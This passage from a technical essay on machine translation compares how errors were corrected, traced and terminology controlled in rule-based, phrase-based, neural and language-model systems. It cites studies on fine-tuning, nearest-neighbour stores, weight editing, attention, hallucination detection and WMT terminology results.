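The list mainly told translators what to watch for, and the department held a training session on it. At the rule-based system's help desk, by contrast, a report about a term went to someone who could change the dictionary.

Developers could still correct some errors whose causes they knew. The misspelling of "audiovisual" occurred only once in the training data, but the system reproduced it several times. Cleaning the data and training again should remove it, though Arnejšek and Unk do not mention anyone doing this. Extra spaces around formatted text came partly from the software that prepared documents for the network, and they became less frequent after developers improved that software.

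Other errors varied too much to fix with a single replacement. In 2019 the department compared 20 pages of raw output, taken from ten documents, with the final human translations. On two consecutive pages, the system translated the abbreviation "CA", which stood for "certification authority", in six different ways.

The department graded the ten documents on its scale for freelance translators, on which a perfect translation gets 100. All ten scored below zero, from −34 to −690. The sample was small and the scale was designed for human work, so these scores show only that the text needed correction before publication.

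### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Developers can correct a finished network without training it again from the beginning. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as sentences that translators have corrected. At each step, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error on these examples. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error:

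new weights = old weights − α × gradient.

The gradient contains the calculated effects, and α sets the step size. The formula uses only the chosen examples. Because all sentences share the same weights, the network can become worse at things it did well before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that fine-tuning a network on one subject field made translation worse in fields it had already learned. Fine-tuning on some language pairs also made translation worse for others, even in large networks trained on many languages.

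Fine-tuning a language model for translation can also harm its other abilities. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to translate into and out of Spanish. Its score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, rose 1.0 point, but its average on general tests fell 11.0 points from 66.8. When the researchers used Arabic instead, the general average fell 8.3 points. They were teaching the model a whole task, so correcting a few errors might do less damage.

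One method reduces forgetting by making it costly to change important weights. Elastic weight consolidation adds this penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

penalty = λ × [F₁(θ₁ − θ₁*)² + F₂(θ₂ − θ₂*)² + …].

Here θ₁* is the old value of the first weight, θ₁ is its new value, and F₁ is an estimate of how much the model's earlier abilities depend on that weight. λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this method, scores on the general tests fell by 1.7 points for Spanish and 0.7 for Arabic, compared with 3.6 to 13.8 points for other methods.

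To estimate F, developers need examples of the abilities they want to protect. The Air Force kept sentences that a routine should leave alone for a similar reason. Both methods protect best against the kinds of damage that developers thought to represent in their examples.

### Corrections in a store of examples

Nearest-neighbour machine translation, or kNN-MT, leaves the network's weights unchanged and keeps corrections in a separate store. It works in four steps:

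1. Software runs existing translations through the network. For each word of a translation, it saves the network's numerical representation of the context together with the correct next word. The context consists of the source sentence and the translation so far.
2. When the system translates a new sentence, it searches the store at each step for the *k* contexts most similar to the current one.
3. It converts the next words saved with those contexts into probabilities, giving more weight to closer matches.
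4. It combines these probabilities with the network's own.

*Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2021) gives the formula for the last step as

p = λ × p(store) + (1 − λ) × p(network),

where λ sets how much the system relies on the store.

Suppose that in the "green house" example the network gives *serre* ("greenhouse") a probability of 0.50 and *maison* ("house") 0.40. A translator has corrected similar sentences, so the store gives *maison* 0.90 and *serre* 0.10. If λ is 0.4, the combined probabilities are 0.60 for *maison* and 0.34 for *serre*, so the system outputs *maison*. If λ is 0.1, they are 0.45 and 0.46, and the system still outputs *serre* despite the correction.

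The method can improve translation considerably without further training. *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2020) tested one German-to-English network on five subject fields, with a separate store for each, and the average BLEU score rose by 9.2 points. The researchers then used one store with examples from all the fields, to see whether unrelated examples would do harm. The average rose slightly, from 42.63 to 43.04, and the results for individual fields changed by between −0.7 and +2.8 points. Some sentences can still get worse when the average score rises.

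In kNN-MT, a correction can take effect from the next sentence. In *Non-Parametric Online Learning from Human Feedback for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), the store starts empty, and each sentence is added once a person has corrected it. On medical texts, kNN-MT scored 43.5 BLEU, while a network updated with the corrections as they arrived scored 43.8. On EU legal texts, kNN-MT scored higher, 48.1 to 47.3.

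*Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2023) found that stores scored about one point lower than fine-tuning when all the examples for a subject field were available in advance. When corrections arrived one at a time, two newer forms of the method did better than repeated updates to the network. Such experiments often use existing reference translations instead of real corrections. *Chunk-based Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2022), for example, simulated a post-editor by adding references to the store after every 250 or 1,000 sentences.

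A store of examples brings back some of the control that the dictionary offered, since people can add an example without changing the network and delete it later. But a dictionary entry applies under conditions that a coder wrote, while a stored example applies when the network represents two contexts as similar. This makes it hard to list in advance all the sentences that an example will affect.

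The search also takes time. *Fast Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2021) calls the original method "prohibitively slow" because it searches the entire store, and limits the search to a much smaller set of examples. The stores in the 2020 experiments held between 450,000 and 770 million entries.

### Editing the weights directly

Some researchers have tried to correct one error by changing a few of the network's weights. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why correcting an error quickly can matter with a case in which Facebook translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to an arrest. An operator can store the right translation of such a sentence in a table that overrides the network, but the override may fail if the wording changes slightly.

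Sinitsin and colleagues trained the last layer of a German-to-English network on a single sentence until it preferred a chosen translation to the alternatives. This succeeded every time, after an average of 2.35 training steps. But each edit lowered the BLEU score on other sentences, originally 34.77, by an average of 0.76 points. When the researchers first trained the network to prepare it for edits, the drop was between 0.17 and 0.35 points.

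The chosen translations were samples of the network's own output, not corrections by a translator. The experiment therefore tested whether researchers could force a particular translation, not whether the edit improved the translation or helped with similar sentences.

Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models*, did test similar sentences. Their English-to-German network had translated "10 yards" in "I live 10 yards away from here" as *10 Meter*. They found another sentence in which it translated "yards" correctly, and changed one layer so that the network would treat "yards" in the first sentence as it did in the second.

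A layer of this kind multiplies an incoming list of numbers, the key, by a table of weights W to produce an outgoing list, the value. The method calculates a change that gives one key K* a new value V* while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹K*)ᵀ.

Here C summarises 100,000 other keys, and Λ depends on the difference between the layer's old output for K* and the desired value V*. Raunak and Menezes then randomly discarded part of the change as a safeguard. Before any edit, the network scored 32.9 BLEU and got all the test inputs wrong.

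| Error | Test inputs corrected | BLEU after the edit | BLEU without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination on one sentence | 1 of 1 | 32.1 | 28.4 |
| Memorised translation | 8 of 10 | 31.6 | 19.0 |
| Error pattern learned from faulty data | 10 of 10 | 29.8 | 17.4 |
| Wrong translation of a word | 2 of 10 | 32.6 | 31.2 |

The edit was least effective on mistranslated words, the kind of error a SYSTRAN coder could correct with a dictionary entry. Raunak and Menezes suspected that this correction should be made in the part of the network that produces the German, but they had edited the part that processes the English. The edit that corrected all ten test inputs lowered the score on ordinary text by 3.1 BLEU points.

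Their study was preliminary, and ten inputs are too few for a reliable success rate. Neither study counted how many sentences became better or worse, so nobody can check the edits against SYSTRAN's eight-to-one standard. But an edit meant to fix one error could lower BLEU on unrelated text, which suggests that the edits would often have failed that standard.

### Corrections in the prompt

With a language model, a user can put the correction in the prompt, the text the model receives before it translates. For example, the user might write that *coeur* means a reactor core in this document. The instruction takes effect immediately and does not change the model's weights, so it cannot introduce errors into other people's translations. The user can undo the correction by deleting the instruction.

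However, the correction applies only to requests that include it, and the model may not follow it, as the Egyptian Arabic results at WMT25 showed. An instruction can also affect more than the user intended, just as the Commission's energy setting turned every *coeur* into a "core".

Further training can make prompts less effective. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* cites earlier work in which models became less able to learn from examples in a prompt after fine-tuning. Showing a model a few good translations to correct its errors may therefore help less after developers have specialised it for translation.

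*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* reports a related problem: methods for preventing general forgetting do not preserve a model's ability to follow translation-specific instructions. A fine-tuned model can therefore keep good scores on general tests while responding less well to a user's corrections. The experiments used models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and the largest current models may follow corrections more reliably.

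The two ways of correcting a language model can therefore interfere with each other. If developers fine-tune a model to remove a recurring error, instructions that used to work may stop working. Users can check for this by rerunning a fixed set of test sentences, with the same prompts, whenever the model changes. Users of a commercial service also depend on the provider to announce changes and keep the old version available while they test the new one.

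## Could anyone trace why a translation came out as it did?

Engineers can record every step a computer takes to produce a translation, whether it uses rules, phrase pairs or a neural network, but learning from that record why a word is wrong is much harder. A coder could find the faulty entry in the European Commission's rule-based system, but only after the developers had built tools for the search. A phrase-based system could list the phrase pairs it had used and their scores. A neural network's record consists of numbers, with no entries to look up, and researchers are still learning how to interpret it.

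### Searching for the "bowl of flight"

The sentence in which an aircraft "changed its bowl of flight" was hard to explain because the Commission's dictionary listed each expression under one principal word. The correct entry for *assiette de vol* was under *assiette*, but the colleague's rule that produced "bowl" was under *manger* ("to eat"), so a coder who looked under *assiette* found nothing wrong.

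According to Wheeler, errors from single words and simple noun expressions were fairly easy to trace. Errors were harder to trace when they came from conditional entries, like the one under *manger*, which depend on other words in the sentence.

The developers first built a concordance, which listed every expression containing a given word, wherever the expression was stored in the dictionary. A coder who looked up *assiette* would also see the rule about eating. But the concordance showed only which entries might apply to a sentence, so the coder still had to work out which ones had been applied.

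A later tool, the SQ printout, listed above each translated sentence the dictionary expressions that the program had applied. A later version also listed the entries that the program had tested and rejected, which helped when the right entry existed but had not taken effect. For example, if two conditional entries matched, the program applied the longer one, even if the shorter one was correct. An entry could also switch off a marker that a later entry needed. Wheeler credits the printout with saving "hours and hours of searching and checking".

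The programs were harder to read than the dictionary. The system the Commission bought in 1976 had about 30,000 lines of code in SYSTRAN's own programming notation, which Wheeler calls "opaque to all but the most experienced and dedicated reader". The Commission hired the Cambridge Language Research Unit, led by Margaret Masterman, to write software that automatically explained the code in plain English. The unit tried it on the routines for homographs, then annotated the whole English-French system. The annotations let a programmer read what a routine did, but could not show which routines had affected a particular sentence.

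By 2001 the Commission's machine translation managers received a printout of every document, with the source text and the translation in facing columns. Petrits and colleagues report that it also showed how the program had analysed the text and which expressions and lexical routines it had used. The officials who had requested the translation did not need to read the printout, since they could leave the tracing to the help desk.

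These tools were useful because they described errors in the same terms that coders used to correct them. Once the printout showed the rule about eating, a coder could narrow its condition. But the Commission's rule-based system was close to unreadable in 1976, and the Commission had to make it transparent itself.

### Phrase pairs and their scores

The manual for Moses, the toolkit behind the Commission's statistical system, demonstrates tracing with a very small model that translates the German sentence *das ist ein kleines haus* as "this is a small house". With one setting turned on, Moses shows that "this is" came from *das ist*, "a" from *ein*, "small" from *kleines* and "house" from *haus*. Another prints the scores.

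If Moses is limited to one translation for each German phrase, it produces "it is a small house" instead. The table compares the two translations. The manual gives both totals, and the other figures for the second sentence follow from its phrase probabilities. The scores are again logarithms, but natural ones.

| Translation | Language model | Phrase pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this is a small house" | −27.09 | −1.83 | −28.92 |
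| "it is a small house" | −27.11 | −3.22 | −30.33 |

The totals differ by 1.40, and the phrase pairs account for 1.39 of that. The phrase table gives *das ist* a probability of 0.8 of being translated as "this is" and 0.2 as "it is", and the logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.39. The language model gives the two sentences nearly the same score. A developer who wanted "it is" would therefore look at the phrase table first.

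A reader can also tell from the record whether the search went wrong. Moses built 453 partial translations of this five-word sentence and discarded 272 of them early. In a run in the manual that kept only one partial translation at each stage, Moses produced "this is a little house", with a total of −30.99. Moses itself scored this worse than "this is a small house", so the search was at fault, not the probabilities.

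A second example is harder to correct. *Ein haus ist das* means "this is a house", but with the default settings Moses translates it as "a house is the". To get the right translation, Moses has to translate the German words in the order *das*, *ist*, *ein*, *haus*. It subtracts one point for each word jumped, counting from the word that would normally come next. The jumps are 3, 2, 3 and 0 words long, so the correct translation loses 8 points, while "a house is the" loses none because it needs no jumps.

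The scores explain why the system chose "a house is the", but they don't identify a rule to change, because each score in the sum is reasonable for some other sentence. Deleting the pair *das*/"the" would break the many sentences in which *das* is an article. Setting the weight of the reordering penalty to zero produces "this is a house", but like any change to a weight, it affects all other sentences too.

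Developers could trace a phrase pair one step further back, to the training sentences behind it. *A Compact Data Structure for Searchable Translation Memories* (Callison-Burch, Bannard and Schroeder, 2005) describes a search tool for translators that used the same kind of automatic phrase alignment as a statistical system. In the paper's English and French parliamentary texts, the phrase "west bank" occurred in 119 sentences. The tool matched it to *cisjordanie* in 116 of them and to three other translations in one sentence each. This gives *cisjordanie* a probability of 116/119, or about 97%, and a translator could read the sentences behind that figure.

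The links were not always right. In a test on 120 German phrases, the tool's first suggestion was correct 86.6% of the time. Common phrases cause a different problem. No single sentence is responsible for a common phrase's probability, so tracing it to its source explains little. In the data for *Scaling Phrase-Based Statistical Machine Translation to Larger Corpora and Longer Phrases* (2005), a companion paper by the same researchers, "respect for the dead" occurred 3 times, but "of the" occurred 290,921 times. When they calculated probabilities from at most 100 occurrences of each phrase, the BLEU score fell only from 0.290 to 0.288.

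*Open Source Statistical Machine Translation* (Koehn and Hoang, 2012) shows a web interface for Moses that displays the phrase pairs behind a translation, the contexts of a phrase in the training data and the differences between two versions of a system. Koehn and Hoang also warn that Moses was not easy to use and took significant expertise. The tools served developers more than translators, and people outside the organisation that ran a system could not use them. When Google Translate produced "Mordor", the public had only the press office's general explanation, although Google's engineers could presumably have looked up the phrase pair.

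### The dispute over attention

In a neural system, researchers first looked for explanations in attention, the mechanism that lets the network draw on different source words at each step. The network represents each source word as a list of numbers, *h*, and takes a weighted average of these lists:

c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ.

The attention weights, a₁ to aₙ, add up to 1. Each weight shows how much of one word's list of numbers went into the average, which may differ from how much that word influenced the choice of translation. Suppose that "house" has a weight of 0.8 when the network produces *maison*. The list for "house" already contains information about the words around it, and the network also uses the French it has produced so far. So the weight of 0.8 is not equivalent to a report from Moses that *maison* came from "house".

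In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention weights on several language tasks and found that the weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance. They also found very different weights that led to the same prediction. Attention weights explain a network's answer poorly if it would give the same answer while attending to other words.

Their experiments covered text classification, where a network assigns a label to a text. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) applied the same idea to translation. It looked for alternative attention weights that would suggest a contradictory explanation without changing the word the network produced, and warned that reasoning from the weights can mislead.

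Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the artificial weights performed less reliably than the ones the network had learned. The learned weights might therefore matter even if others can sometimes produce the same output.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention could offer one explanation among several, whereas the critics wanted to know whether it identified what had determined the output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side. A translator can use attention weights as a hint about where to look in the source, but unlike an SQ printout, they are not evidence of a cause.

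### How much did the source sentence matter?

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured what share of a neural system's choice of each word comes from the source sentence and what share from the translation so far. Their method starts with the score of the chosen word and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.45 and 0.15. Nothing is lost on the way, so at the end

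share of the source + share of the translation so far = 1.

In an English-to-French network, the source sentence's share of the influence on each predicted word fell as the translation grew longer. When the researchers gave the network the beginning of an unrelated French sentence and let it predict the next word, the source's share dropped sharply, even if that beginning was only one word piece long. This fits the usual account of hallucination as a loss of the source's influence.

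Inputs can count against a word as well as for it, but Voita and colleagues ignored the negative contributions, a choice that affects the results. They had looked at some results that included them and found that the patterns did not seem reasonable. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but it makes the tool's results weaker evidence when they match what people expected.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a low source share could identify naturally occurring hallucinations. It applied a related measure, ALTI+, to the suspicious translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had collected. The table shows how many of the translations flagged by each method were hallucinations when the method flagged enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations. A fully detached hallucination shares no content with the source.

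| Method | Fully detached hallucinations | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence in its output | 31.0% | 13.9% |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 67.4% | 12.5% |
| Quality estimator (COMET-QE) | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Comparison of meaning (LaBSE) | 70.3% | 25.9% |

The source share was more than twice as precise as the network's confidence at detecting fully detached hallucinations, but no more precise at detecting hallucinations in general. This is probably because the method averages over all the words of a translation, so a half-correct sentence can get a normal score. About a tenth of the translations in this collection were hallucinations. Hallucinations are far rarer in ordinary output, so false alarms would make up a much larger part of what each method flagged there.

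LaBSE, the best method overall, is a separate model that compares the meaning of two sentences and has no access to the translation network. An operator who only wants to catch hallucinations may therefore not need to look inside the network. Internal signals did better in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023). Its detector was trained on the contributions of individual word pieces, and it beat classifiers based on quality estimation or large pre-trained models in English-Chinese and German-English tests.

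Dale and colleagues also used the source share to repair translations. Their software generated several alternatives to a flagged translation and kept the one with the highest source share, which worked about as well as choosing with COMET-QE. This method can replace a bad translation without anyone finding out what caused it. A low source share indicates that the network made little use of a source sentence about the view from a hotel window, but it doesn't explain why the network produced a sentence about friendly staff instead.

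### Meaning across languages

KANT, Caterpillar's translation system, used a language-neutral representation that its developers had designed and could read. Recent research suggests that large language models form something similar during training, although nobody designed it and it is much harder to read.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied which attention heads, the many small units in a model that each compute their own attention weights, matter for translation. They gave models a few example translations followed by a new sentence, but spoiled the examples. The translations were either in a mixture of languages or in the right language but unrelated to the source sentences. The researchers then replaced the activity of one head with its average from prompts with good examples. If the correct next word became much more likely, that head carried the information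 that the spoiled examples lacked.

In 20 translation directions, fewer than 1% of the attention heads made a marked difference. In one Google model with 12 billion weights, about 5 of 1,024 did. The heads that mattered for the target language were mostly different from those that mattered for the meaning. With the language heads switched off, the models could no longer keep to the right language. Adding activity at the important heads could also make a model translate without an instruction. If a model answers in Russian instead of Kazakh, the language heads are a plausible place for an engineer to start looking for the cause.

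In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose that language models translate by reading the source into a shared space of meanings and writing the target language from it. They tested 56 translation directions between eight languages and found that some attention heads were among the 20 most influential in every direction. Switching off the ten most helpful heads reduced BLEU about twice as much as switching off ten random heads in the same layers. It also made the models worse at multiple-choice questions in a single language, so these heads are not used only for translation.

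Brinton and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B further on Xhosa, a South African language. Training on translated sentence pairs raised its Xhosa-to-English BLEU score from 16.84 to 24.88. Training instead on ordinary text, mostly in Xhosa and with no translations, raised it to 24.81. A smaller model got 73% of the improvement from ordinary text. The models had already learned other languages, possibly from translated text, so the experiment does not show that translations are unnecessary.

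This result makes tracing harder. With a phrase-based system, a developer could look for the translated sentences that a phrase pair came from, as with "west bank". If untranslated Xhosa text can improve a language model's translations, a choice of word may not come from any translated sentence. The result does help to diagnose poor translation across a whole language, since the cause may be weak knowledge of Xhosa rather than a missing link between Xhosa and English.

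The sharing between languages is incomplete. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. The models often reused parts of the same internal machinery, but not uniformly, so an explanation that holds for English may fail for another language. Brinton and colleagues expect that other translation mechanisms exist alongside the shared space. Their models had only 3 to 8 billion weights.

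Other researchers try to explain individual outputs. They look for patterns of activity that seem to stand for concepts, called features, and map how these lead to the next word. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes evidence from such maps that the middle layers of a model use a space of meanings shared across languages. It suggests that models do worse in languages other than English partly because they split words in those languages into more pieces, which activate the shared machinery less strongly.

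*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used these maps to study cases where a model had failed. The researchers could get the model to produce the correct output, mainly by strengthening features that were already active. This comes closest to what a SYSTRAN coder did with the SQ printout, because it links a specific error to specific parts of the system and tests the link by changing them. But the researchers had to group the features by hand, using automatically generated descriptions of what each one meant.

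These descriptions of features can be misleading. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites findings that such methods also find "interpretable features" in untrained models. The features also vary from one training run to the next. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature does what the label suggests. Changing the feature and seeing the predicted effect is better evidence.

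### Asking the model

Most users of a commercial language model cannot inspect its internal activity, but they can ask it to explain a translation. If a user asks why it wrote *maison* instead of *serre* in the "green house" example, it might answer that the text mentions painted walls. A translator can use this explanation because it is easy to check against the text and, if true, is a good reason to prefer *maison*.

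The answer may still be wrong about why the model chose the word. The model generates the answer the same way it generates the translation, and nothing ensures that the answer matches the earlier computation. The model might have chosen *maison* only because it is the more common word, and still have given the same answer about the walls.

A user can test the answer by deleting the mention of the walls and asking for the translation again, several times if the output varies. If the model still writes *maison*, it did not need the walls to make that choice. If it switches to *serre*, the walls probably influenced it, though the user still does not know how. A SYSTRAN coder needed no such test to find out which entries the program had used, because the SQ printout listed them.

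## Can users again dictate terms and style?

Users can again set the terms and style of a translation, with less help from specialists than they needed in 2001. When translating single sentences, the best systems use the terms in a short glossary about 99% of the time. They miss more terms in long documents, and a glossary in a prompt does not guarantee a translation the way a dictionary rule did. High scores for glossary use are also a poor guide to whether a term was right for the text.

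### Settings in the rule-based system

In 2001 the European Commission's rule-based system, ECMT, had three kinds of setting for terms and style. According to Petrits and colleagues, a user could select up to three of 36 subject fields, including energy, where *coeur* was translated as "core". Users with special needs also had a code that switched on their private dictionary.

The third setting was the type of text. French minutes of meetings are written in the present tense and English ones in the past, so the program Wheeler describes changed the tense when a user chose "minutes". It also had to turn perfect tenses into pluperfects and futures into conditionals, and translate *demain* as "the day after" instead of "tomorrow". Some verbs in subordinate clauses had to keep their tense, depending on their meaning.

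For letters, the program replaced the polite closing phrase with a suitable one in the other language. English imperatives normally become French imperatives, so "Cease fire!" becomes *Cessez le feu !*, but French manuals use the infinitive. With the setting for manuals, the program therefore translated "Fit the oil filter" as *Monter le filtre d'huile*. The developers noticed this difference while translating maintenance manuals for the aircraft maker Aérospatiale.

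These settings worked because programmers and coders had written rules for each of them, so users could not ask for a style that nobody had programmed. Only the Commission's coders could enter terms. In 2001 the Commission was still hoping to give users an interface for private dictionaries, and it expected the hard part to be making private terms override the main dictionaries.

### When "Commission" became a fee

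Translators who used MT@EC, the Commission's statistical system, kept asking the developers to include terms from IATE, the EU's terminology database. They trusted its validated terms more than old translations and expected the terms to help the system too. Foti reports that the developers tried this for English into Hungarian, and the BLEU score fell.

The developers found translation errors as well as a lower BLEU score, which alone would be weak evidence against the terms. The system had begun to translate "Commission", as in "European Commission", as *jutalék*, a payment for services, instead of the correct *Bizottság*.

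This happened because the IATE database records a term only if its meaning is not the primary one in EU usage, so it listed the fee but not the institution. The omission doesn't mislead a translator, who can see whether a text is about a fee. ECMT's dictionary had handled such cases with a default translation and conditions for the exceptions.

MT@EC used the terms it was given, but the terms came without conditions, so users could not specify when a prescribed translation applied.

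### Forcing a term into the output

Statistical systems did allow a more selective method. In Moses, the toolkit behind MT@EC, a person or a program can mark a word in the source text and attach a translation. In the German sentence *das ist ein kleines haus*, for example, someone could mark *haus* and prescribe "dwelling". One setting makes Moses ignore its own phrase pairs for the marked word, and another lets the prescribed translation compete with them. In both cases the language model still helps choose the surrounding words.

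Marked-up input takes effect without retraining. But somebody has to decide which occurrences of a word to mark, and Moses inserts the translation exactly as written. The inserted word can therefore have the wrong ending in languages such as Hungarian, where a noun's ending depends on its role in the sentence.

A neural network has no phrase pairs to replace, so researchers changed the search for the best translation. Hokamp and Liu (2017) developed a form of constrained decoding that groups partial translations by how many of the prescribed word pieces they contain. The search keeps the best few in each group and accepts a finished translation only if it contains all the prescribed pieces.

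Suppose a user requires *maison* in the "green house" example. The network may give *je veux une serre* a higher probability, but the search cannot output that sentence because it lacks *maison*. *Je veux une maison* stays in the search because it is ranked only against other partial translations that contain *maison*.

The extra groups slow the search. If the search keeps 10 partial translations in each group and the prescribed terms have 4 word pieces in total, there are 5 groups (for 0 to 4 pieces), and the search may have to extend 50 partial translations at each step instead of 10. Post and Vilar (2018) made the search faster by dividing a fixed total of partial translations among the groups. With a total of 10, each group has room for only two, so the search can discard a good translation early.

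Constrained decoding guarantees only that the term appears somewhere in the output. Jaswal (2025), in *It Takes Two*, warns that it can make sentences awkward or ungrammatical. In inflected languages, for example, a sentence may need a different form of the term from the one in the glossary. WMT (2026) lists *wał rozrządu* as the Polish for "camshaft" in the sample data for its terminology task, but the sample translation needs *wału rozrządu* in one sentence and *wale rozrządu* in another. Constrained decoding that forces the glossary's exact wording would get both wrong.

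### Training a network to use a glossary

Dinu and colleagues (2019) applied the glossary through the training data instead of during the search. A program inserts the prescribed translation into the source sentence, beside the word it translates. The network might receive "I want a green house *maison*", with marks that separate the French word from the English ones. Since *maison* also appears in the human translation, the network learns to copy such words into its output. When someone later uses the system, the program inserts terms from their glossary in the same way.

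The search runs at its normal speed, and the network can fit the rest of the sentence around the term. But Jaswal points out that this method, unlike constrained decoding, does not guarantee that every term appears.

Much of this training may be wasted. Liao and Melero (2026) observe in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* that glossaries often prescribe the word a model would have chosen anyway, so the model can get the example right without using the glossary. They had an earlier version of their model translate the training examples with no glossary and kept only those in which it missed at least one term, which removed 47.5% of them.

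They then trained several models on equal numbers of examples. When trained only on easy examples, the model used 78.7% of the prescribed terms in a later test, compared with 89.9% when trained only on hard ones. The gain was largest for Russian (15.7 points), although the terminology examples contained no Russian, so the model had apparently learned to consult a glossary and not just memorized a set of terms.

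However, the 11-point gain comes from comparing two extremes. The filter gained only 1.3 points over a random sample of unfiltered examples, because the unfiltered data already contained many hard examples. Liao and Melero expect a larger benefit where hard examples are rarer.

They also put the glossary entries into dictionary form and left the translations unchanged. The model therefore had to learn to add the right endings, which plain constrained decoding cannot do.

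### Formality and style

English uses "you" for both the familiar German *du* and the polite *Sie*. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) marked English training sentences according to the form used in their German translations. A user could then mark a new sentence the same way to request either form.

These marks work much like ECMT's text types, but developers only have to label examples, not write grammar rules. The network learns which pronouns and verb forms belong together. Users can still choose only from the styles that developers have labelled.

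With a language model, users can describe the style themselves. An official can write that a text is the minutes of a meeting and that the English should be in the past tense, without a developer first having to program a setting for minutes. But the model has no hand-written rules for handling difficult subordinate clauses.

Some styles are hard to describe, such as the manner of a particular literary translator. Researchers can instead change the model's internal activity while it translates. In a simple version of this method, software adds a fixed list of numbers to the activity in one layer:

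h′ = h + αv.

Here *h* is the original activity and *h′* the changed activity. The list *v* is the average difference between the model's activity on texts in the desired style and on other texts, and α sets its strength. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025) used a more selective version on literary texts. They found and strengthened internal features that distinguished a translator's style. This moved the output closer to that style while preserving translation quality.

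Users of commercial services cannot normally steer a model in this way, so they have to rely on instructions and examples.

### The three conditions at WMT 2025

Researchers have tested glossaries much more thoroughly than control of style. Semenov, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*, compared 20 systems on sentences from SAP's online help pages. The systems translated 500 sentences from English into each of German, Russian and Spanish. The organisers chose sentences in which SAP's post-editors had corrected a term, so the right term was often not the one a machine would choose by itself.

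Each system translated the sentences under three conditions:

- With no glossary.
- With the right glossary, usually one or two entries per sentence. For example, the German for "consumption model" was *Verbrauchsmodell*.
- With the same number of ordinary words taken at random from the sentence, such as "include" and "want", together with their translations in the human reference.

The third condition tests whether a glossary helps because it contains the right terms or merely because it reveals part of the reference translation.

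The leading system, o3-term-guide, apparently used OpenAI's o3 model with the glossary written out as explanatory statements. Its terminology accuracy, the share of prescribed terms that appeared in the prescribed translation, was 99.1% with the right glossary and 49.2% with random words. The organisers checked for the terms in the right glossary in both cases, so the second figure is how often the model used the right term without being told, not how often it followed its instructions.

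The difference is clearer with Jaswal's system, DuTerm, because Jaswal also counted how often it used the random words as listed. DuTerm combined a neural translation network with a language model that corrected the network's output. The table gives averages for the three languages. The last column is chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how much the output overlaps with the reference in words and short sequences of letters.

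| List supplied | Right terms used | Random words used as listed | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 70% | 61.6 |
| Right glossary | 98% | 74% | 70.1 |
| Random words | 46% | 99% | 66.4 |

DuTerm followed both the right glossary and a list of random words from the reference almost perfectly. The glossary raised its chrF++ score by 8.5 points and the random words raised it by 4.8, so more than half of the apparent gain in quality may come from being given any part of the reference.

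DuTerm scored highest in every language when it had the right glossary and followed it. These results do not support Jaswal's conclusion that letting the language model handle terms flexibly gives better translations than strict enforcement.

The test also leaves out the problem the Commission had with IATE. The organisers took the translations from the reference, so even those for the random words fitted the sentence. Nobody tested whether a system would follow an entry that was wrong in context, such as *jutalék* for the European Commission. A system that uses 99% of the listed terms might follow such an entry too.

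### Prompts, small models and repeated checks

A plain prompt was enough for fairly high accuracy. The organisers' baseline, the small commercial model GPT-4.1-nano, used 90.7% of the prescribed terms. Some specially trained systems did worse. *Lingua Custodia’s participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) reports that training two small open models to use prescribed terms raised accuracy by more than 10 points on average. But Lingua Custodia's main entry reached only 70.2% in the official results.

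Another small system, laniqo, used 99.3% of the terms, slightly more than o3-term-guide. It generated 100 translations of each sentence and ranked them by quality and by whether they contained the terms. Its chrF++ score was 61.7, against 71.0 for o3-term-guide. Semenov and colleagues suggest that laniqo traded quality for terminology. But it scored 55.0 without a glossary, one of the lowest scores, so much of the gap probably comes from its weaker underlying model.

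*Multi-Agent Orchestration for Terminology-Constrained Machine Translation in Industrial Localization* (Di Rosa, 2026) describes how the translation company DATAmundi uses four language models in sequence. The first analyses the text, the second translates it, the third corrects the translation and the fourth reviews it. The prompts for translation, correction and review all deal with the glossary. On the WMT 2025 sentences, the full system used 99.4% of the terms and had a higher average chrF++ score than any entrant. Di Rosa ran this test for the company after the competition ended, so it is less independent than the official results.

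Small changes to the prompts and the arrangement of the system had large effects:

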